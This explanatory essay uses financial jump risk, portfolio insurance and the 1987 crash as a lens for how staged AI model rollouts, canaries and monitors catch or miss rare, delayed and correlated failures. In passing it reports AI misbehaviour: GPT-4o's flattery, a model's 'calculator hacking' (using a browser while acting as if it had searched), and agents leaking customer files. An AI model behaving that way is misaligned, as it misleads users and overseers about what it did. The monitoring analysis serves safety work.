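Until a jump comes, the hedged seller appears to be doing slightly better than expected. Suppose the share in the example falls by 20% in a single jump once every ten years on average. The chance of such a fall in any three months is about 2.5%, so a fair price for the option includes about 0.16 to cover it. The seller keeps this 0.16 as apparent profit in 39 quarters out of 40 and loses about 6.3 in the other. The gains and losses cancel out over many years, but there is a 61% chance that five years will pass without a jump. A seller with five years of steady profits may therefore have a good hedge, or may not have faced a jump yet.

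*Calibration and Hedging under Jump Diffusion* (He, Kennedy and colleagues, 2005) found the same pattern in a simulated market where jumps came about once every 44 years. In each of 500,000 runs, a seller sold a straddle, which combines a call with a put (the right to sell at a fixed price), and hedged it for six months with shares alone. The seller made money in almost all of the runs. Option prices in this market included extra compensation for the risk of a jump, so the average result was a profit, equal to 12% of the straddle's original price. But whenever a jump came, the seller lost money, and in about a fifth of those cases the loss was almost three times the original price or more.

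### How a jump breaks a guaranteed floor

Fund managers face the same problem when they promise that a portfolio won't fall below a set value. One common method is constant proportion portfolio insurance, which Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, analysed with and without jumps. The manager sets a floor, the value that the portfolio must have today in order to deliver the guaranteed sum at the end. The cushion is the amount by which the portfolio exceeds the floor. The manager then decides how much money to put into risky assets with a simple rule:

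**exposure = m × cushion**

The multiplier *m* is a fixed number greater than one. Any money not in risky assets goes into safe bonds. When the risky assets fall in value, the cushion shrinks and the manager sells some of them. If the cushion reaches zero, everything goes into bonds.

Suppose the portfolio is worth 100, the floor is 80 and *m* is 4, and ignore interest. The cushion is 20, so the manager holds 80 in shares and 20 in bonds. If the shares fall by 30% in thirty equal steps and the manager sells after each one, the portfolio ends at about 84.7, above the floor. If they fall by 30% in one jump, the 80 in shares becomes 56 and the portfolio is worth 76, which is 4 below the floor.

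A sudden 25% fall would have taken the portfolio exactly to the floor. In general, a single fall of 1/*m* wipes out the cushion. A larger cushion doesn't help, because under this rule the exposure grows in proportion to it. Fund managers call the risk that a jump pushes losses past a limit before anyone can cut the exposure "gap risk".

Cont and Tankov derived the probability that this happens at some point over *T* years:

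**P(loss) = 1 − exp(−T · ν((−∞, −1/m]))**

The term ν((−∞, −1/m]) is the average number of jumps per year in which the risky asset falls by at least 1/*m*. The rest is the standard formula for the chance of at least one random event. If falls of 25% or more come once a century on average, a manager with a multiplier of 4 has a 4.9% chance of breaking the floor within five years. The formula assumes that the manager trades continuously, so faster trading can't reduce this figure.

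Cont and Tankov fitted a model with jumps to daily share prices from December 1996 to December 2006. A 5% chance of loss over five years corresponded to a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and about 6 for General Motors. The chance of loss is very sensitive to the multiplier. For Microsoft, the fitted values imply a chance of only about 0.2% with a multiplier of 4.

These estimates are based on little direct evidence. A multiplier of 5.5 fails if the price suddenly falls by about 18%, and a 5% chance of that in five years means it happens roughly once a century. Ten years of prices can't show much about events that rare, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumption that falls become rarer with size at the same exponential rate for large falls as for moderate ones. That assumption fitted the data well, but the data were mostly smaller moves.

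Cont and Tankov point out that the theory leads to an odd conclusion if prices never jump. The manager can always sell in time, so the floor is safe whatever the multiplier *m*. As long as shares are expected to return more than bonds, the manager can raise the expected return without limit by increasing *m*, at no risk to the guarantee. A manager who believes this will take on more exposure because the safeguard seems reliable, and will lose more if it fails.

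Good performance can also make the eventual loss bigger. In Cont and Tankov's calculations, the chance of breaking the floor was similar for the two companies, but the expected size of the loss was much larger for Microsoft. Microsoft had the higher expected return, so by the time a large jump came, the cushion would have grown and the manager would have been holding more shares.

Once the portfolio falls through its floor, the rule keeps all of it in bonds until the end of the investment period, so the investor also misses any later recovery in share prices. Colaneri, Mancinelli and Oliva (2024), in *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance*, simulated the strategy on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2006 to 2013 with a multiplier of 10. The portfolio fell through its floor in the collapse of 2008 and held no shares when the index recovered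 from early 2009 onwards.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The best-known test of portfolio insurance came on 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. Estimates of the sums covered before the crash ranged from $60 billion to $100 billion, according to Abken's *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Most clients were large institutions, especially pension funds.

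These institutions could have protected themselves by buying puts on the index, but Abken explains that the exchange-traded options were unattractive. They lasted nine months at most, came with only a few strike prices, and included a right to exercise early, which the institutions didn't need but would have had to pay for. Their managers instead imitated a put by selling index futures as the market fell. The value of these contracts rises and falls with the index, so gains from selling them would offset losses on the shares. To calculate how much to sell, the managers used the Black–Scholes model, which assumes that prices do not jump.

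Even in calm markets, the managers ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches, because constant updating took time and money, according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson 2007), a Federal Reserve history. In the week before the crash, the S&P 500 fell by more than 9%. By Friday evening the managers had not yet made all the sales their models indicated, so they began Monday with a backlog.

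On Monday morning, sell orders on the New York Stock Exchange so far outnumbered buy orders that many shares did not open for trading. At 10 o'clock, half an hour after the usual opening, 95 shares that made up 30% of the S&P 500's value were still closed. When they opened, their prices were sharply lower. For anyone waiting to sell, these were jumps, because there had been no trades at the prices in between. The futures market opened on time, but S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29%, much more than the index itself. Managers who sold futures late in the day therefore had to accept prices well below the quoted value of the shares they were protecting.

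Yet Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, concluded that most programmes did not fall below their promised minimum returns, though many did worse than expected. Rubinstein had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he was not a neutral judge, but he acknowledged that the crash undermined two of the strategy's preconditions, cheap trading and continuous prices. He also found that the differences between programmes' results probably depended more on how much was already hedged than on how much the managers traded during the crash. Cautious programmes, with perhaps half of the portfolio already hedged, probably did better than aggressive ones.

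The managers' own selling may have made the fall worse. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, reported that three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on 19 October, and that three insurers sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in the futures market. It blamed an "illusion of liquidity", in which each manager assumed there would be enough buyers. That assumption was reasonable for one seller but not when many had to sell at once. The task force recommended circuit breakers, which are rules fixed in advance that halt trading when prices move too far.

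Others gave portfolio insurance less of the blame. Rubinstein estimated that it accounted for perhaps 12% of the change in net sold positions on 19 October, and doubted that this was substantial given investors' other worries. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* attributed 12% to 24% of the selling volume in S&P 500 futures to it. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), examined the theory that portfolio insurance and automated trading between the futures and stock markets had together driven prices into a downward spiral. It concluded that this mechanism could explain at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices, and that the wider fall had caused this adjustment.

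The disagreement is about how much the selling moved the market. Either way, a plan to sell during a fall needs buyers at each step down. A model of one investor's hedge assumes those buyers will be there, an assumption that gets weaker as more investors adopt the same plan.

### Options bought beforehand

After the crash, Rubinstein expected investors to rely less on trading strategies and more on actual options. A put bought in advance pays out according to the final price, regardless of how the price got there, so its holder doesn't have to trade during the fall.

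Options can also protect someone who has sold an option. Shares alone fail as a hedge because their value moves in a straight line with the share price, but other options have curved values, and a suitable mix can follow the curve of what the seller owes. In one test of this in a simulated market, the seller hedged for three months and adjusted the hedge between three and twenty times. The table gives the standard deviation of the seller's profit or loss, a measure of how widely it typically varies, as a multiple of the position's original value.

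| Adjustments in three months | Shares only | Shares and three options | Shares and five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.676 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.679 | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.124 | 0.035 |

Adjusting a hedge made only of shares twenty times instead of three barely reduced the risk. Adding five options reduced it by about 95%, even with only three adjustments. More frequent trading helped once the options were in place, because most of the remaining risk was ordinary hedging error.

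The choice of options depends on which jumps the seller expects. In the six-month test by He and colleagues, one seller's hedge assumed that jumps would be large rises, when most were falls. The standard deviation was 0.219, hardly better than the 0.238 for a hedge with shares alone. A seller who gave roughly equal weight to a wide range of possible jumps reduced it to 0.023, slightly better than one who knew the true probabilities. A seller can therefore do well without good estimates, as long as the hedge covers a wide range of jumps. This is useful because He and colleagues also found that the sizes of possible jumps are hard to estimate from option prices.

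Another hedge needed almost no trading. The seller bought five options at the start, chosen to match the straddle's value three months later, and replaced them once. This brought the standard deviation down to 0.012, and it was only 0.018 even with the badly wrong assumption about jumps.

These results come from a simulation without trading costs, in which the options were always available at a price consistent with the model. Protection costs more in real markets. Merton expected the Black–Scholes formula to undervalue options with strikes far from the current share price, because only a jump is likely to make them pay off. These are often the options an investor would want as insurance against a crash. If a jump can be of any size, no finite set of options can remove the risk completely.

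An option also just moves the loss to its seller. Some managers of insured portfolios have passed on their gap risk by issuing what Cont and Tankov call "crash notes". Buyers receive extra interest, but get back only part of their money if the portfolio suddenly drops by more than, say, 5%.

### Less borrowing and more capital

An investor can also hold less of the risky asset to begin with. *Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk* (Liu, Longstaff and Pan, 2002) works out how much an investor should hold if prices and volatility can both jump. If prices move continuously, an investor who has borrowed to buy shares can always sell quickly enough to avoid ruin, but if prices can jump, the only sure protection is never to hold a position that is "one jump away from ruin".

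The risk of a sudden jump sets a firm limit on borrowing. If the worst possible jump is a fall of 25%, the investor must keep exposure below four times their wealth, since at four times the fall would wipe out their wealth. The arithmetic is the same as for the insured portfolio, with the investor's whole wealth in place of the cushion. If a jump could make the shares almost worthless, the investor should not borrow to buy them at all.

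Most investors should stay well below the limit. Liu and colleagues based the size and frequency of jumps on almost 200 years of American share returns, which included eight months with falls of 20% or more. Those falls averaged 25%, so they assumed a fall of that size about once every 25 years. For a moderately risk-averse investor, the best exposure was 2.31 times wealth without jumps and 1.93 times with jumps in price alone. When volatility could jump too, the best exposure rose slightly, to 2.01 times, because in their model the reward for holding shares improves after a crash.

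The effect was larger in a more extreme example, where the possible jump was a 90% fall once a century. The best holding was then typically less than half of what it would have been without that risk. Bolder investors had to cut back the most, because they would otherwise have borrowed heavily.

Monthly returns are a rough measure of jumps, because a month leaves plenty of time to trade. But Liu and colleagues argue that a jump has much the same effect on an investor as being unable to sell for a while. In both cases, the investor has to keep the same position through a large change in price. An investor who expects to be locked in for a week should therefore choose a position that can survive a bad week.

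Any remaining loss must come out of capital, the money an investor or firm has available to absorb losses. The option seller in the earlier example needs about 6.5 to survive a fall to 80, on top of the original payment for the option. If the share became worthless overnight, the seller would need 48. Capital lets the seller pay what is owed and stay in business, but it doesn't reduce the loss.

The money must also be available at once. Carlson describes how the large price changes of October 1987 led to record margin calls, demands that traders immediately pay cash to cover their losses. By noon on 20 October, two members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house, which settles trades between its members, had not received money that it owed them. This started false rumours that the exchange was insolvent, which kept some investors from trading. On the New York Stock Exchange, many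 dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly had bought heavily early on Monday, 19 October, to support prices. As prices kept falling and their losses grew, they became less able to continue.

### When every price jumps together

Merton proposed spreading jump risk by selling options on many different shares and delta-hedging each one. If each company's jumps come from its own news, the occasional losses average out. Suppose a firm holds 100 positions like the one in the example, each with a 2.5% chance per quarter of losing 6.45. It collects about 16 in total for taking this risk and expects to lose about the same amount from two or three jumps. The standard deviation of the result per position falls from about 1.0 for a single position to 0.1 for the hundred, and it approaches zero as the firm adds more.

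This depends on the jumps being independent. If all 100 shares fall by 20% together, the firm loses 645, far more than the 16 it collected. Merton knew of no studies of whether the jumps of individual shares were related to the movements of the whole market, and suggested testing whether the returns on well-diversified portfolios contain jumps. The S&P 500 is such a portfolio, and it lost about a fifth of its value on 19 October 1987. *Utility based pricing and hedging of jump diffusion processes* (Zahn, 2018) makes the same objection to Merton's proposal. In a typical crash, prices jump across the whole market, so an investor who has sold options on many shares to spread the risk may have accumulated it instead.

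## How far does the comparison with hedging hold for a staged rollout?

A fund manager who sells shares as they fall and a developer who releases a new version in steps both depend on adjusting in time. Both methods limit how much is at stake when something goes wrong, but not whether it does. Ideas from finance can therefore describe fairly exactly what a ramp (the schedule by which a staged rollout raises its share of traffic) can protect against. The comparison is imperfect because a developer has no options market and no long record of past jumps, but can test the model in advance and change it, which a trader can't do with a share.

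### Matching the parts

The fund manager's cushion corresponds to the harm the service can tolerate, which was 1,000 harmed sessions for the invented service with 10 million sessions a day. Selling shares corresponds to reducing the percentage of traffic sent to the new version, and a rollback reduces that percentage to zero.

A price that moves in small steps corresponds to a harm rate that changes little within one response time. If the harm rate rises gradually over weeks and the developer can respond in hours, the developer has time to reduce exposure before the cushion runs out. If the harm rate goes from zero to 2% within a minute, the loss depends on how much traffic the new version already had, just as the option seller's loss depended on the shares already held.

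The manager's floor broke when shares fell by more than 1/*m* in a single jump. A similar limit for the developer follows from the loss identity, if no harm remains after rollback:

**largest tolerable harm rate = tolerable harm ÷ (sessions per hour × response time)**

Suppose the developer gives the new version 1%, 5%, 25% and then 100% of traffic on successive days, and needs three hours to respond to a fault. The table shows this limit for each day. The last column shows the highest harm rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, if every earlier session on the new version went well.

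| Day | Share of traffic | Sessions that day | Largest tolerable harm rate | Highest rate still plausible after earlier clean days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 8% | No evidence yet |
| 2 | 5% | 500,000 | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 million | 0.32% | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 100% | 10 million | 0.08% | 0.0001% |

A fault that is present from the start and easy to see has almost no chance of getting through. After a clean first day, the harm rate would have to be more than 500 times the highest plausible rate to exceed the limit on day 2. The ramp is a very good safeguard as long as the harm rate stays similar from one day to the next. However, the limit falls by a factor of 100 in four days, so the service could survive a jump in the harm rate to 5% on day 1 but not on day 2.

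The table also applies only to faults that someone can recognise in a single session. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to count, because no single compliment proved that anything was wrong.

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, turned the idea of a cushion into an algorithm. The developer sets a budget for the total harm a release may do and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, called the risk of ruin. Harm is the new version's effect on some measured outcome, added up over everyone who received it. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left. It then gives the new version to as many users as it can, up to half of them, without making the chance of exhausting the budget too high. Exposure grows with the remaining budget, as the manager's did with the cushion, but also as the evidence improves.

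In simulations with an acceptable risk of 5%, the actual risk was about 1.2% under four patterns of outcomes. In a fifth, the new version's effect got worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within 5% because it relies on each stage resembling the earlier ones. Li, Mao and Bojinov warn that a sudden drop could also make it fail. Their method has the same weakness as delta hedging, and this weakness appears even without a jump if conditions keep getting worse between adjustments.

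They also applied the algorithm to simulated data based on a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had set their schedule without an explicit budget, but it roughly matched one that the algorithm produced when it saved part of the budget for later stages. Engineers may therefore already be holding some risk in reserve, even when they haven't set a formal budget.

An option seller keeps adjusting the hedge until the option expires, whereas a ramp ends when it reaches 100%. After that, the service is fully exposed, and the only adjustment left is a halt or a rollback.

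### What a clean ramp can rule out

A failure that occurs in one session in 10,000 should appear about ten times on the first day of the ramp, and the chance that it doesn't appear that day is about one in 22,000. A failure that occurs in one session in a million is harder to find. The first three days contain 3.1 million sessions, so it should appear about three times before full release, but there is a 4.5% chance that it doesn't appear at all.

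But the developer also has to notice the failure. If the monitor catches 30% of failures, the expected number of alerts in those three days is 0.93, so the chance that the developer goes to full release without having seen an alert is e^(−0.93), or about 39%. The failure then occurs ten times a day, and the monitor will probably catch one within the first day. Ten failures would be a nuisance if they were garbled answers, but could be a disaster if they were deleted databases.

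If *n* sessions pass without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* sessions are clean is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is 3.

After 100,000 clean sessions, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as three in 100,000, or 300 failures a day at full release. If the rate were any higher, a clean first day would have been less than 5% likely. The 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number may well be zero. With a monitor that catches only 30% of failures, the limit rises to 1,000 a day.

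With a perfect monitor, the developer needs three million clean sessions to bring the limit down to ten a day. A 1% canary would take 30 days to provide them, while the ramp takes three days. The ramp is faster because it exposes far more people each day.

Drug safety experts use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For the invented service, the monitor's 30% catch rate is the measure of thoroughness, and the 3.1 million sessions correspond to the number of patients. Any quick ramp can miss harms that appear late, just as a one-day trial would miss an illness that starts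 in the sixth week.

### Faults that take days to appear

Microsoft has published unusually detailed evidence on slow faults. Its Azure cloud service goes through hundreds of software rollouts a day, and a system called Gandalf monitors them and stops those that seem to be causing trouble. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes two analyses that the system runs at once. The fast one compares faults on each machine in the hour before and the hour after an update, and can reach a decision in about five minutes. The slow one searches 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

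Most catastrophic problems at Azure appear within an hour of an update, but some take much longer. In one case, Gandalf detected a fault more than 32 hours after the update. In another, an update to networking software caused machines to crash 24 to 72 hours later, because an upgrade script had missed one hardware revision and left old firmware running with a new driver. Gandalf detected this at the canary stage. Microsoft Azure also says that some faults don't appear for several days, and that a fault can be tiny in each cluster of machines but serious across the whole network.

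Gandalf's record is good. Over eight months in 2018, it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, and no bad update to that software caused a major outage. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production. Among more than 1,200 regional rollouts of the software that manages the cloud, it missed two real problems. One had incomplete logs, and the other produced generic timeout errors that hid the cause.

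Delayed faults are also harder to trace. One faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate trouble. When a customer's update later failed because it needed the folder, Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the customer's update. People can also misjudge the cause of a failure. When Gandalf stopped another rollout at the canary stage, the team responsible was sure that the errors were unrelated and asked to continue. The team investigated and found the fault in its own update only after Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage.

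Whether a ramp helps with a delayed fault depends on what triggers the fault. If the delay runs from when each user or machine gets the new version, the earliest group fails first. With a ten-day delay, the first 1% of users on the invented service would start to have trouble on day 11, three days before those who joined on day 4. That would give the developer a useful warning if the same users had stayed in the first group and someone was still monitoring them separately. If a calendar date or an outside event triggers the fault, every group fails at the same time.

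Gandalf covers only failures caused by a recent change to code or settings. Microsoft handles random hardware faults, power cuts and long-standing software glitches separately. Gandalf's signals are mostly crashes, restarts and error codes, not bad advice.

Even with these signals, engineers have to decide how much each fault matters. A portfolio's losses are all measured in money, but a timeout and a lost disk have no natural common unit. Gandalf lets teams weight each type of fault from 0 to 100, and teams had changed the default for 47% of fault types. When the researchers removed the custom weights for new faults, Gandalf's recall (the share of real problems it caught) fell by about 73%.

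An AI developer would need similar weights to set a single limit on harm. It would have to decide, for example, how many sessions of flattery are as bad as one session in which an agent leaks a customer's files. Without such weights, the developer can only set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

### Forecasting without a price history

Cont and Tankov could learn little about once-a-century jumps even from ten years of share prices, and a new model has no record of its own. Its predecessor's record helps only if the two models behave alike. But unlike a trader, who can't run next year's market in advance, the developer can run the new model thousands of times before release.

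In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this advantage to learn more from a small test than the rule of three allows. The rule counts only actual failures, whereas they estimated each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular harmful behaviour. A query with a one in 10,000 chance will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but near misses like this help predict what will happen at a larger scale.

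Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so they studied how the worst one changes as the number of queries grows. They converted each probability *p* into a score:

**ψ = −log(−log *p*)**

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores, plotting the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score gives roughly a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in each test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

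As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
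| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6 |

Even if a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful answers, it could give advance warning that a day's 10 million sessions will include a query that produces a harmful answer one time in six.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance that it would produce any useful instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000.

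The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. For the worst query, the average error was a factor of about 50.

The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. For the invented service, one day of full release handles 100 times as many queries as one day of a 1% canary, which is well within that range. A month of full release handles 3,000 times as many, which is slightly outside it. The forecasts also assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions. This is a more serious limitation, because people on a real service tend to repeat and share queries that work.

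Measuring very small probabilities usually takes a lot of computing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less. It makes an unsafe copy of the model, samples the copy's answers and reweights them to recover the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples, the method could estimate a chance of harm of around one in 10,000. The paper also shows that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

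Even innocent rewording could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so testing one query reveals little about a similar one. A forecast therefore depends on which queries the tester chooses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, met the same problem when they estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs no access to a model's internal workings, but it needs an explicit distribution of prompts, and the results varied substantially with the distribution chosen. They recommend using the estimates to compare models, not to predict how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

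Replaying real conversations avoids some of this, because real users wrote the queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of OpenAI's work on this method. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many behaviours hardly changed.

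The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but there were actually 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues think most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

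A canary stage is a good check on this kind of error. If each case is one session, 100,000 sessions would contain about 35 cases instead of the two the developer expected, and running the same automated grader on the first day's traffic would probably reveal the mistake. A canary helps much less with a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, or about once a day at the invented service. OpenAI notes that such a failure is also unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million conversations.

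When a test reveals a problem, the developer can retrain the model, remove a tool or cancel the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Traders can reduce their holdings, but they can't make the share less likely to jump. This is probably the developer's most important advantage over a trader, though it applies only to failures that the tests can find.

### Insurance exists, but not much of it

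For a developer, the nearest equivalent to an investor's option is an insurance policy that pays if the model fails. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that pays if a model's accuracy drifts below an agreed level or if the model produces discriminatory results. Like an option's, its payout depends on a measured outcome, so the policyholder doesn't have to react in time.

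Few firms sell policies of this kind. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* calls the market for explicit AI cover "early and thin", and explains that demand is low because large losses haven't yet appeared. The lack of losses also leaves insurers with little history to price from. An investor can usually buy a put on a large company's shares within seconds, but a developer has no comparable market for protection against a rise in its model's harm rate.

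Some companies may have cover for AI agents without having asked for it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from ordinary policies that weren't designed for them. The estimate comes from AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents and so has an interest in selling specialised cover. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, which makes it clearer what is covered but leaves customers with less protection.

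Insurers also face the problem that undermined Merton's plan to spread jump risk over many shares. If thousands of customers use the same model, one bad update could cause losses for all of them at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports a warning from Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that dependence on a few model providers makes such correlated losses more likely. AIUC's severe scenario involves about $100 billion in direct losses. According to the study behind that scenario, insurers restricted terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001 until governments agreed to share the risk. Similarly, a developer who waited until after the first large AI failure to buy insurance might find none for sale.

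Even a generous insurance policy transfers only the financial loss. A put option compensates an investor in money, which is what they lost, but a payment to a developer doesn't recover leaked medical records or undo bad advice someone has already followed.

### Failures that begin after the ramp

Suppose the invented service completes its ramp without trouble, and on day 30 a failure begins in 1% of sessions, perhaps because a website the model often reads has changed or users have discovered a harmful trick. The failure affects about 4,167 sessions an hour and passes the limit of 1,000 in 14 minutes. The loss would be the same if the developer had given everyone the new version on day 1.

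The clean record before day 30 would also have been misleading. The new version would have handled about 263 million sessions by the end of day 29. With a perfect monitor, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below one a week. That estimate would have been correct for the conditions of those 29 days, but it did not account for a change in them. The option seller with five years of steady profits was in a similar position.

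Behaviour changes after release. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's releases and found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger within a single deployment than between consecutive deployments, though the largest changes tended to come with new releases. OpenAI also updated system prompts during this period, so the variation doesn't all come from users or outside events. But a developer who stops watching closely when the rollout ends would miss much of it.

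A ramp can also miss failures that need many copies of the new version at once. Suppose a failure occurs only when two agents running the new version interact, and would happen 1,000 times a day at full release. When 1% of agents have the new version, only 0.01% of random encounters involve two of them. The developer should expect 0.1 cases on day 1, 2.5 on day 2 and about 63 on day 3, which may be enough to catch the problem. If the failure needs ten copies together, the expected number on day 3 is only about 0.001, so the first day of full release is effectively the first test. Li, Mao and Bojinov's algorithm wouldn't help, because it assumes that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version others have.

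| Failure | Expected cases on day 1 | Expected cases on days 1 to 3 | Cases per day after the failure begins, at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions, from the start | 10 | 310 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million sessions, from the start | 0.1 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Two new copies must meet | 0.1 | 65 | 1,000 |
| Ten new copies must meet | Almost none | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1% of sessions, from day 30 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

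A staged rollout therefore catches failures that the release itself causes, if they are frequent, visible and quick to appear. Many ordinary software faults are like this, so engineers are right to value the method. It is likely to miss failures that are rare, delayed, triggered from outside or caused by many copies acting at once. A slower rollout helps with some rare and delayed failures, but no schedule protects against a failure that starts after everyone has the new version. The loss then depends on how soon a monitor detects the change and how quickly someone acts on it.

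## Can a monitor see a sudden failure coming, and how soon can it detect one?

An operator warned of a sudden failure could reduce exposure first, so the failure would do little more harm than a slow decline. Financial markets are a good place to look for such warnings because researchers have minute-by-minute prices and many thousands of price jumps to study. They have found some warning signs, but none that would justify a halt on its own. A failure that has already begun is easier to detect, and statisticians can estimate the shortest delay that a monitor can achieve.

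### Activity before a price jump

News seems to explain few of the sudden jumps in share prices, so earlier prices might give some warning of the rest. *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) counted a jump whenever a share's price moved more than four times as far in one minute as its average one-minute move over two hours. About 160 American shares each jumped seven or eight times a day, but each company had only one relevant news item every three days. In the two minutes after a news item, a jump was only about twice as likely as usual.

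Joulin and colleagues suspected that most jumps start within the market. At any moment, the offers to buy or sell a company's shares cover only about 0.001% to 0.01% of its total value. The dealers who post these offers tend to withdraw them at any sign of trouble. A chance run of orders can therefore leave hardly anyone to trade with and make the price jump.

*The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) argues the opposite, that jumps are almost always associated with news and tend to follow it closely. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a jump, since a low threshold includes many moderate moves. But when Joulin and colleagues doubled their threshold, they still found one jump per share every day and a half, about twice the number of news items.

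The origin of a price jump matters because trouble that starts inside a market may be visible while it builds. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, studied 300 American shares over five years. After grouping jumps that came close together and leaving out market-wide events, they had 106,680 clusters. Only 1,073 of these began within a few minutes of news about the company.

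On average, volatility started to rise up to 75 minutes before the jumps without news, and offers to trade became slightly scarcer in the last 15 minutes. Before the jumps with news, both hardly changed. The researchers explain the build-up as a self-exciting process, in which each price move prompts some traders to react and so makes further moves more likely, much as an earthquake causes aftershocks. News comes from outside the market, so there is no reason for volatility to rise beforehand unless the news leaks.

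These averages include only cases where a jump followed, so they don't show how often volatility rises for an hour and then subsides. Someone would need to know that before acting on a rise. Single jumps are also hard to tell apart. Marcaccioli and colleagues tried to classify individual clusters by the shape of their volatility. Given one cluster with news and one without, their method would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also used volatility after the jump, which isn't available in advance.

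Later work is less encouraging. In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) examined 37,452 jumps and found that only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item. Yet in about half of the jumps, most of the activity came after the jump, which is the pattern that Marcaccioli and colleagues had associated with news. Aubrun and colleagues think that contagion explains many of these cases. One share jumps for reasons internal to the market, traders treat the jump as news, and other shares jump within the same minute with little warning.

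Failures of AI services also differ in how much warning they give. Grok's image editing spread as users copied one another, so a rise in such requests might have given X some warning. xAI's code update of July 2025 changed Grok's instructions in one step, so the replies it posted the day before would probably have given none.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have a more general theory of how to recognise an approaching collapse. It compares a system to a ball resting in a valley. If the valley is deep, the ball soon rolls back after a push. As the valley gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, which is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point, the valley disappears and the slightest push sends the ball somewhere else.

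A simple equation shows how to measure it:

**xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + random shock**

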